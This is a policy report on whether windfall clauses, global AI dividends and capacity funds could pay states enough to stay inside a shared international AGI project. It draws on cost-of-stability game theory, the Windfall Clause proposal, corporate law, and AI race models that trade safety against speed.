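# Windfall clauses and global AI funds as payments to keep states inside a shared AI project

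## Why a shared AI project might need outside money to hold together

Several proposals aim to spread the gains from artificial intelligence beyond the firms and countries that build it. Under a windfall clause, an AI developer binds itself in advance to give away a share of its profits if they grow extremely large. A global AI dividend would regularly pay cash to people everywhere, funded by AI profits or the returns on shares in AI firms. A capacity fund would pay for skills, data and computing power in countries that lack them.

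All three are forms of benefit sharing. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis list several reasons people favour it, including faster growth in poorer countries and the wish of many states for some say over the technology. Other reasons are strategic. A leading state could make access to AI's benefits conditional on common safety rules, and a state that expected a share of the gains anyway would have less to fear from "losing" an AI race. These strategic reasons suggest a more demanding use for the money, which is to hold a shared AI project together. If some member states could do better by leaving for a rival project, could a windfall clause, a dividend or a fund pay them enough to stay?

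### What states would share, and what leaving means

A shared project is an AI programme that several states or groups own, govern or accept jointly. Small ones already exist. In September 2026 Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million for a model under development at LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's Montreal start-up, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The proposals discussed here are far larger. They include a "Multinational AGI Consortium" and a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory", which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that could do more or less all the economically useful work people do.

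Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an unusually concrete design based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. Its author describes the design as work in progress and expects it to be wrong in the details. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and of the votes. Eight other founders, chosen for their intelligence ties to Washington or their place in the chip supply chain, would share 15% of the equity, and later investors could buy another 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", including non-members that agree to stop training frontier models. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that refused these terms would lose their AI-related trade with the project.

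One reason for states to pool their efforts is cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an American-led project with allies because several governments could spread the debt over their balance sheets, and the allies have resources that the United States needs. Forethought adds that a shared project could gain foreign talent and a first claim on scarce chips. Safety is another reason, because a project with no close competitor can slow down at a dangerous moment, and Forethought thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable.

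*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), however, points out that few states have an obvious reason to create a global project, because a successful one could become powerful compared with any single member state.

A state defects when it leaves or refuses the shared project and builds or joins a rival one. Buying some services elsewhere does not count as defection. Japan, for example, works closely with the United States on advanced chips and AI standards, but a Japanese scholar quoted in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) expects it to keep accepting cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses. Senior members may be tempted to defect too. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country a kill switch for the project's data centres and split the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)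 among the founders, in case the United States tries to take full control once AGI exists. Defection by any member creates a second project and a race between the two, in which each side is tempted to save time on safety.

### Who might leave

A state or group's outside option is what it could get for itself by defecting. The United States and China have the best outside options. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Either the United States or China could carry on without a shared project. Forethought does not propose China as a founder because it presumes the United States would refuse, but it would encourage China to join later.

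The middle powers are harder to judge. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, reports that Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are all trying to build their own "sovereign" AI systems. Abecassis and colleagues believe that such countries could probably produce frontier models within a few years if they pooled their computing power, but would need to invest much more to keep up afterwards. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, outlines such a project and insists that no single country could manage it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) estimates that even an effort confined to robotics and industrial AI would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national instruments could plausibly supply only tens of billions now. By comparison, five American companies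 may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

On those figures, the threat of a middle-power rival at the frontier is weak today. But these countries also make things that the leaders cannot easily replace, including lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, so they may be able to influence who wins the race even if they could never win it themselves. Forethought imagines them threatening, among other things, to start a joint programme of their own, an "Airbus for AGI", or to supply China instead of the United States.

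A poorer state has a different outside option, which is to side with a rival. Two blocs already compete for such states. Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips, and Beijing launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. By November, The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counted 26 signatories to Pax Silica and 37 members of WAICO. Neither is a shared project in the full sense. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, and Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* noted that WAICO began without a budgetary mechanism. But both show how governments behave when two sides bid for their support.

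Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese AI initiatives within three weeks. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* says it wanted technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules. The Korea Times reports a Kazakh investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves the American chipmaker Nvidia, and a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025. Washington disliked the arrangement. In August, Reuters journalists saw a draft letter warning partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with conflicting initiatives, according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it, but by October the department was saying much the same in public. China has made official grants or loans for AI-related activities in at least 77 low- and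 middle-income countries, according to the AidData research lab. It has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Anyone who wants to pay a poorer state to stay in a shared project is therefore likely to be competing with another patron.

Groups inside a country can also try to pull it out. When the Philippines joined Pax Silica, its government agreed to build a 4,000-acre industrial hub with the United States and claimed that the hub would create up to 200,000 jobs. The Irish Times' *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (2026) reports that farmers and hundreds of Aeta, an indigenous people, will have to make way for the hub, and that at full demand it would need three times as much water as the area has in the dry season. Demonstrators marched against the pact in Manila in November. The front-runner for the presidency in 2028 is the daughter of a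 former president who moved the country closer to China. Money paid to the national treasury might not help the farmers, and a later government might not feel bound by the bargain.

### Three states and a shortfall of 200

A small example shows why a project can break up even when its members would produce more by staying together. Three states, A, B and C, produce 1,000 a year together. Any two of them could leave and produce 800 a year between them. One state alone produces nothing.

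Splitting the 1,000 equally gives each state about 333. Any two then have 667 between them but could have 800 by leaving together, so A and B leave and take 400 each. C, which now has nothing, can offer A 500 to change partners and keep 300. That leaves B with nothing and a reason to make its own offer. Unequal splits don't prevent this, because the two states with the smallest shares never have more than 667 between them.

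For the project to hold, each pair of states must receive at least 800. The minimums for the three pairs add up to 2,400, but this counts every state twice because each belongs to two pairs. The three states therefore need 1,200 in total, or 400 each. The project yields only 1,000, and the shortfall of 200 is called the cost of stability.

The idea comes from Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, a paper in the branch of game theory that studies which groups form and how they divide their gains. The authors imagine an outside party that wants the players to work together. It offers the whole group an extra payment, Δ, on condition that nobody leaves, and the members divide that payment along with what they produce themselves. A division belongs to the "core" if no subgroup could do better by walking out. In the three-state example the core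 is empty. Write G for the original situation and G(Δ) for the same situation with Δ added to what the full group has to divide. The cost of stability is then

$$\mathrm{CoS}(G) = \inf\{\Delta \ge 0 : \mathrm{core}(G(\Delta)) \neq \emptyset\}$$

or, in words, the smallest outside payment with which at least one division leaves no group a reason to go. The payer is an external subsidizer: its money is not part of what the members already have to divide. A payment meant to make staying better than defecting is a stabilizing transfer.

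How much outside money the project needs depends heavily on what two states could produce if they left together. If a pair could produce only 600, the three states would need 900 in total to stay, and the project's 1,000 would cover that with 100 left over. If a pair could produce 900, the three would need 1,350, leaving a shortfall of 350. Each extra 100 that a pair could produce outside adds 150 to the total needed.

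Whether the project needs outside money also depends on who holds the outside options. The three states in the example are identical, unlike real states. Suppose that A could produce 800 with or without one partner, and that B and C could produce nothing without A. The project could then pay A 800 and the other two 100 each, and nobody would gain by leaving, even without outside money. A project in which the United States holds most of the computing power might look like this. Its members would quarrel over shares, but the project would have enough to keep them all in. Outside money becomes necessary when several overlapping groups could each run a good rival project. That is closer to a world in which the middle powers can build frontier systems together, or can take their chip-making equipment to either superpower.

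Two simplifications in the model matter for AI. First, Bachrach and colleagues give each group a fixed worth, whatever the other players do. In a race, a rival project's worth depends on how fast the remaining members go, and the state left behind may end up with something worse than nothing; Forethought speaks of "total disempowerment". Fear of that could keep a state in the project for a small payment, or drive it to start its own programme early. Second, the model treats every gain as replaceable with money. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, doubt this where one group of states controls the technology, because the others may fear falling behind in relative terms and want security guarantees as well as economic transfers. A cash payment of 200 may therefore be too little even if the arithmetic is right.

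### Five tests

The outside party in the 2009 model has the money, offers it only if every member stays in the group, and keeps its promise. This report uses five questions to assess how closely a windfall clause, a dividend or a capacity fund could meet those conditions.

1. Does the money come from outside what the members divide? Taking 200 out of the project's 1,000 and handing it back to the members changes nothing, which is why a levy on the project's own profits may not count. Forethought's 10% of equity for countries in good standing raises the same doubt.
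2. Is it large enough? In the example a subsidy of 150 fails just as a subsidy of zero does, since some pair can still gain by leaving. The sum must also keep pace with whatever a rival is offering.
3. Does it arrive before the decision to defect? The example has no calendar. Governments commit themselves on budgets, chips and alliances years before an AI project could earn enormous profits.
4. Does a defector lose it? A payment that a state keeps after leaving makes leaving more attractive by exactly as much as it does staying.
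5. Will the payer actually pay? States have to believe so at the moment they choose, and by the time the money falls due the payer may no longer need them.

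## How a windfall clause works

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI company could distribute its profits in the usual way up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it with all of humanity. Almost no company would expect to reach that ceiling, so the promise would cost little to make.

Six researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI developed the suggestion into a proposal, first in a short account, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), and then in a full report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). They replaced Bostrom's fixed ceiling with thresholds that rise with the world economy. They also wrote that they were not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

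### The promise and the payment table

A signatory could be a company, a state, a university or a group of researchers. The 2020 report deals mainly with private companies because they lead AI development and because their duties to shareholders raise legal problems. The signatory makes a contract with a distributor, which receives the money and passes it on. "Profits" means the company's annual income before income tax, including its subsidiaries' income. To decide what the company owes, the parties compare that figure with gross world product (GWP), as estimated by an agreed body such as the World Bank.

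| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax, so each rate applies only to the slice of profit that falls inside its bracket. If *p* is the company's profit as a fraction of GWP, its payment *d*, also as a fraction of GWP, is

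$$d(p)=\begin{cases}0 & p\le 0.001\\ 0.01\,(p-0.001) & 0.001<p\le 0.01\\ 0.00009+0.2\,(p-0.01) & 0.01<p\le 0.1\\ 0.01809+0.5\,(p-0.1) & p>0.1\end{cases}$$

A company that earned 2% of GWP would give away about a tenth of its profit. One that earned 10% of GWP, which O'Keefe and colleagues find difficult to imagine, would give away about 18%.

The main example in "The Windfall Clause" is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when an OECD forecast puts gross world product at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The paper uses 2060 because AI experts' median forecast had AI outperforming people at all economically relevant tasks by about then. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, somewhat more than Americans gave to charity in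 2018.

Nearly all of that money comes from the top slice, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The OECD forecast may not allow for advanced AI, and an AI capable of earning one company $5 trillion might also make the whole economy much larger. If GWP were twice as high, at $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would fall just short of the 20% bracket, and the company would owe only about $45 billion. Splitting the $5 trillion equally between two signatories in the original economy has the same effect. The clause therefore collects much less when AI enriches many companies and countries together than when one company captures an extraordinary share of the world's income.

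O’Keefe and colleagues offer the table only as an illustration, and list six aims that any version should meet:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can easily work out whether a signatory has paid what it owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the amount depends on the size of the world economy at the time.
- **Adequacy:** the payments are in proportion to the problems they are meant to ease, such as mass unemployment.
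- **Pre-windfall commitment:** a signatory pays small sums as it approaches windfall profits.
- **Incentive alignment:** a signatory is always better off earning more.
- **Competitiveness:** a signatory can keep up with companies that have not signed.

The 1% bracket is meant to serve the fourth aim. It matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and it would let the distributor practise while the stakes are low. It would also give a court some evidence that the company intended to be bound. For a shared AI project, though, these small early payments may be the only ones that arrive while states are still choosing sides.

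A company could instead owe a share of its stock market value, or hand over shares when its profits or value passed a set level. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that companies with better prospects might promise less, because the same promise costs them more in expectation. Smaller promises might persuade the leading developers to join, but would also shrink the fund if one of them won.

### What companies would owe in 2026

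In 2018 Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the first threshold. It earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of that year's gross world product of $85.8 trillion. Apple had the second-highest profits, well below the threshold.

Nvidia, probably the most profitable AI-related company of 2026, has also crossed the threshold. If GWP is about $120 trillion, the 1% rate starts at pre-tax profits of $120 billion and the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion. Nvidia reported operating income of $130.4 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026. On that figure, it would have owed roughly $104 million, though operating income only approximates pre-tax profit because it leaves out interest and investment gains.

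Nvidia's profits have risen steeply since. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports a net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October. Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16% to 18% this year, which implies a pre-tax profit of about $79 billion for the quarter. Four such quarters would total about $315 billion, or 0.26% of GWP. The clause would take 1% of the $195 billion above the threshold, so Nvidia would owe just under $2 billion, or about 0.6% of its profits. An error of $10 trillion in GWP would change the bill by only $100 million.

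Nvidia's profits would have to grow almost fourfold to reach the 20% bracket, and at that point it would owe only $10.8 billion a year. By comparison, the investment deal involving Nvidia in Kazakhstan alone is worth up to $10 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, because neither has reported annual pre-tax profits anywhere near the $120 billion above which payments begin. It is also doubtful that the clause as drafted covers Nvidia, because the 2020 report is aimed at companies that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, and Nvidia mainly sells the chips. If only the AI laboratories signed, the clause would miss some of the largest profits AI has produced so far.

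### Where the money would go

O’Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors and leave open which of them, or which mixture, a real clause would use.

Under the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would give grants to whichever projects did the most good for the money. Much of the design is meant to prevent governments from interfering. Managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. Several managers would have to agree to each grant, and the fund could limit how much any one nation received. Its charter could also give an outside party the right to sue managers who strayed from the fund's purpose. Because people in richer countries might resent getting nothing, the fund could spend a set amount in every country, possibly in proportion to population.

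The Windfall Trust would instead make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. It could pay money out or invest it for people not yet born. To guard against seizure by a host government, the clause could name several trusts in different countries and cut off any that fell under improper control. The trust might also buy the company or its assets, perhaps with the consent of most beneficiaries, which would return some of the money to the original investors.

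The third distributor, the AI for Good Fund, would fund the use of AI to meet the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Separate teams, or "pods", would work on areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. An oversight body would open and close pods and divide the money among them. National governments could sit on its board, alongside AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

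None of the three distributors was designed to hold an alliance together. Payments meant to do that have to give the most to the states that would do best outside the alliance, and these are mainly rich. The Wellbeing Fund would tend to send its money to the poorest countries, where it does the most good, and the Trust would pay a Dutch or South Korean citizen the same as anyone else. A state's people would also keep their share if the state joined a rival project. A clause could name a different kind of distributor, since the formula for collecting the money does not depend on how the distributor spends it. But a clause with this political purpose might lose some of the goodwill that is supposed to persuade companies to sign.

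None of these designs would change who controls the technology, either. O'Keefe and colleagues say that they address who should benefit from advanced AI and largely avoid who should control it. Even a version of the clause that paid in shares would use non-voting shares. This would disappoint states that join a shared project mainly to get a say in how AI develops.

### Whether American law permits the pledge

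O'Keefe and colleagues think the pledge is lawful, even though directors have to act in their company's interests and the pledge could mean giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. They concentrate on Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state.

Delaware courts give directors wide discretion under the business judgment rule, and they accept that a gift can benefit a company by earning goodwill. They also require gifts to be reasonable. Their guide is the federal tax code, which limits the deduction for corporate gifts to 10% of taxable income. In the only Delaware case on the point, the court allowed a museum donation that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

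A large windfall payment could easily exceed those levels, but *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company made it. The paper compares the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

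To estimate the expected cost, they suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion case by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year for ever. They take 10% off for each year of waiting, which reduces the whole stream of payments to a present value of $64.9 billion, and 1% of that is $649 million. This is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in cash that year. (The more usual method of discounting, which divides by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.)

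The argument gets weaker as the windfall gets closer. By O'Keefe and colleagues' method, a company that saw a 10% chance of owing the same sums starting in ten years would face an expected cost of about $170 billion. Its directors would find that much harder to defend to shareholders as a payment for goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, and call the project time-sensitive for that reason.

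The law is more helpful once a company has signed. The distributor would have rights under the contract, and American courts tend to enforce promises to charities. Shareholders would probably have only three years from the signing to challenge it, because Delaware courts do not treat each later payment as a new wrong. "The Windfall Clause" warns that a court could depart from precedent because the contract is so unusual, and that a company rich enough to owe a windfall might also be powerful enough to avoid paying. The paper also looks briefly at Chinese law and finds that it actively encourages companies to be socially responsible, but none of its authors is an expert on Chinese law.

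### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a company that signs to earn goodwill among customers, recruit more easily and face less pressure from governments. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and some have protested against their employers' military and government contracts. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research by Nyborg and Zhang, who found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. A company that seemed about to capture a large part of the world's income could expect demands to tax it, regulate it or take it over, and a promise to share the money might soften those demands. The promise could also discourage a foreign government from seizing the company's assets, because that government and its people would already stand to receive a share, and other countries would object to the seizure.

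An odd precedent comes from Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo. It made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political embarrassment. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

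The timing also suits the company, because its reputation improves when it signs and the bill comes much later, if ever.

### Evasion, investment and tax

The most obvious worry is that a company owing hundreds of billions of dollars would try to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways it might do so. A signatory might move its profits to a parent or sister company, so their clause would bind the parent and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. It might pay the money out to shareholders first, but company law allows dividends only from what is left after liabilities, which would include a legally binding windfall debt. Or it might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would itself count as profit. If the clause took two-thirds of the income from an asset worth $3 trillion, it would also take two-thirds of the price, so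 shareholders would lose by selling for less than $3 trillion.

These are sensible answers, though O'Keefe and colleagues expect that other loopholes remain. In the shorter account, they concede that the clause probably cannot by itself stop a company from deliberately breaking its commitment. A company can also keep its profits down legally. If it spends its income on research and computing power, it reports less profit and owes less. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about wasteful spending of this kind, which is one reason they want obligations to rise smoothly. But in a race to build better AI, the spending might not be wasteful, and a signatory could put nearly everything it earned into its next system for years.

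Critics could also object that the clause takes too much, leaving companies too little to reinvest. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research that higher corporate taxes tend to reduce investment, and they expect a similar effect from the clause. But they argue that the heavy rates apply only to profit levels no company has yet reached, so the rates should have little influence on decisions today. Even at the top rate, a company would keep half of each extra dollar, and one with profits above 1% of GWP could still invest enormous sums. They add that slower innovation might be acceptable if some of the harm from innovation falls on the public.

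They are less sure what to do about competitors that have not signed. Investors may prefer a company that can keep all its profits, which would leave more public-spirited companies short of capital and affect the race between them. Their best answer is to pay the distributor in shares. The company could then raise money by selling new shares whose claim on the windfall comes before the distributor's. This would protect new investors, but the more capital the company needed, the less the distributor could count on. They write that the clause may not be worth pursuing if no design avoids such perverse incentives.

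O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxing the profits would have more democratic legitimacy than a windfall clause, and that governments are better at making companies pay. In their 2019 paper, they even allow that taxation might be preferable overall. Their case for the clause is partly practical. It needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and a company might accept a voluntary promise more readily than a tax because the promise would win it praise. They also think it better to settle the matter before a winning company has the money to lobby against a tax.

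For a shared project, the 2020 report's most important argument for a clause over a national tax is that the tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. If an American company earned the windfall, an American tax would do nothing for Canada or Kazakhstan unless the US government chose to pass the money on, whereas a distributor could send it abroad directly. But a private contract cannot stop a government from taxing the same profits. The report proposes that an independent body could let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but not a poorly designed national one. That would settle what the company owed the distributor, but the host government could still take so much that the company had difficulty paying both.

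### Whether anyone has signed

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause by late 2026, though the industry knows about the idea. OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report, and Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* noted in 2023 that two of the report's authors, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, were working at OpenAI and a third, Allan Dafoe, at Google DeepMind.

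The leading laboratories have set aside shares instead. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company was valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the stake worth nearly $50 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund would receive another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has not yet disclosed. Like a payment under a windfall clause, the gift would grow with the company's success. But the extra shares are at the board's discretion and Anthropic would wholly own the fund, so nothing announced so far gives an independent distributor a right to them.

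OpenAI has something closer to a binding promise. Its controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to more shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the warrant will give the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

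Both arrangements could produce money well before any company earned 1% of GWP, which is an advantage over the clause. Anthropic has mentioned donations to nonprofits, payments to "specific populations" and help for workers as possible uses. It has not said who will choose between them, and neither company has promised any of the money to foreign governments.

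## Whether pledged profits reduce the pressure to race

A pledge might help a shared project before anyone receives a payment, because a competitor that expects a share of the gains no matter who wins has less reason to cut corners to come first. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly write that spreading the money across borders could make countries compete less fiercely for AI's benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this idea to firms by adding a windfall clause to an existing model of an AI race.

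### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster hits every team.

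A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can still win, but only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. Winning would then be worth just under *s* − Δ to it, where *s* is the leader's safety, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

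$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, and only 0.3 if enmity is 1.

Extra teams increase the danger in this version of the model because they make a close second place more likely. A higher *μ* reduces the danger because skill then matters more and skimping on safety matters less. More information can also increase the danger. For example, when two teams have a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Expected safety falls to about 0.81 if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 0.77 if both teams know both capabilities.

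Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. If maximum capability and enmity stayed the same and capabilities were public, merging five teams into two would raise expected safety from about 0.55 to 0.77. A shared project would therefore reduce some of the pressure to race even without a pledge, as long as nobody left it.

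### What a pledge changes

Bova and colleagues add two quantities. The pledged share, *τ*, is the part of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, written here as *w*, measures how little the firms value the causes that receive it. If *w* is 0, a firm likes the donations as much as keeping the money. If *w* is 1, it likes them no better than a disaster. The payoffs become

$$\text{winner: } (1-\tau w)\,s \qquad\qquad \text{loser: } \big[(1-\tau)(1-e)+\tau(1-w)\big]\,s$$

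The gap between winning and losing shrinks from *es* to *e*(1 − *τ*)*s*. Winning itself is also worth less, by the factor 1 − *τw*. Firms therefore behave as if their enmity had fallen to

$$e'=e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

and the leader's safety rises to Δ/*e*′, or to 1 if that is lower.

If the firms pledge everything, the gap disappears and they choose full safety. But if *w* is 1, *e*′ equals *e* and even a large pledge changes nobody's behaviour.

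So a lot depends on *w*, which Bova and colleagues vary freely instead of estimating. If a firm cared only about its own money and survival, winning and then giving away everything it had won would be the same to it as losing, so its donation enmity would equal its enmity towards its rivals. A firm that liked the causes would have a lower *w*.

### Two worked cases

In the first case the firms sign early, before any of them knows who is ahead. Once the race starts, they learn everyone's capabilities. There are two firms, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 0.5. When *μ* is at least as large as *e*, Armstrong and colleagues' results put expected safety without a clause at

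$$\frac{\mu}{(n+1)\,e}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{e}{\mu}\right)^{n+1}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of firms. This gives 1.333 × (1 − 0.422), or about 0.771. Each firm wins half the time and gets half as much from its rival's success as from its own. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.75 × 0.771, or about 0.578.

If both firms pledge all their profits, they choose full safety and each gets 1 − *w* whether it wins or loses, where *w* is its donation enmity. They gain from signing if 1 − *w* is above 0.578, so *w* must be below about 0.42. A purely self-interested firm, with a donation enmity of 0.5, would refuse.

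The second case is a late clause, which the firms negotiate when they already know who is ahead. The leader has a lead of 0.3, so without a clause it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 0.6. Donation enmity is 0.3. The smallest pledge that brings full safety is

$$\tau=\frac{1-s}{1-ws}=\frac{0.4}{0.82}\approx 0.49$$

where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. The leader gives away nearly half of the prize but no longer runs a 40% risk of disaster, and its payoff rises to 1 − 0.49 × 0.3, or about 0.85. The other firm's payoff doubles from 0.30 to about 0.60. Bova and colleagues show that this smallest pledge is also the one the leader likes best, provided that any pledge suits it at all.

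### Danger and second thoughts

Firms have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous. In the first case, raising the number of firms from two to five lowers expected safety without a clause to about 0.55 and each firm's payoff to about 0.33. The firms would accept a full pledge at any donation enmity up to 0.67. Even the self-interested firm would sign, because it would probably lose anyway, and with the pledge it would lose safely. Higher enmity and a lower maximum capability also increase what firms gain from a clause. Bova and colleagues sensibly advise against making the race more dangerous to get signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

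They also conclude that firms would seldom want to withdraw from an early clause once they knew their positions. Their evidence is that the highest acceptable donation enmity is usually greater for a late clause than for an early one. For a leader at safety 0.6, the limit is 1/(1 + 0.6), or 0.625, for a late clause and 0.42 for an early one. But this comparison shows only that the firms could often agree on *some* clause after learning their positions, not that the leader would keep the clause it had already signed.

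The payoffs are less reassuring. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead in the two-firm race chooses full safety anyway, so any pledge only lowers its payoff. Two randomly drawn firms are that far apart 56% of the time. If both firms had pledged everything early, with a donation enmity of 0.3, each would get 0.7 under the clause. The leader would do better without the clause whenever it would have chosen a safety level above 0.7 on its own, which happens in about 68% of races. The firm in second place always gains from keeping this clause, so the pressure to cancel it comes from the leader, which would also be the hardest party to hold to it. In a shared project, the United States would be in the leader's position today.

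### If one competitor refuses

The clause that Bova and colleagues recommend takes effect only if every competitor signs. They take the idea from assurance contracts, which work like a crowdfunding campaign that charges nobody unless it reaches its target. The condition prevents a competitor from staying out and enjoying the safer race without giving anything up. But it also gives every competitor a veto, including one that expects to win easily.

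A partial clause would still improve safety in the model. If only the leader in the second case pledged 49%, the other firm would share in the leader's donations if it lost and keep everything if it won. The leader's safety would then rise from 0.6 to about 0.75, still well short of 1.

A newer model reaches a similar result for promises to slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. If one laboratory alone slows to the pace that would be best for all three, it achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would. The closest real attempt at a common promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. It covers safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has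 no penalties and does not limit speed. It also has no Chinese signatories.

In Bova and colleagues' model, firms make no further decisions about the clause after signing it. There is only one winner, who pays as promised, and nobody renegotiates. Bova and colleagues name several winners, repeated negotiation and competitors other than firms as subjects for later work. *Whether the winner would still pay* is a large, separate problem.

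The single round matters because competitors who can watch each other may hold back without a clause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed or stop at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of play, the leader runs a certain distance ahead of what is safe, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. A firm can risk pausing because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. If real competitors behaved like this, there would be less racing for a pledge to prevent than the one-round model implies.

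### How much of the prize they would have to share

The two worked cases require pledges of 49% and 100% of profits. Under the payment table in the 2020 proposal, even a company that earns a tenth of gross world product would pay far less, about 18% of its profits. In the second case, an 18% pledge would raise the leader's safety only from 0.6 to about 0.69.

Gan's model also suggests that modest sharing would have modest effects. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The prize for commercial leadership makes up half of the laboratories' potential gains. If it made up only a quarter, they would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. A pledge would achieve this reduction only if the winner gave up two-thirds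 of its prize, assuming that the money left the industry and the laboratories placed no value on it.

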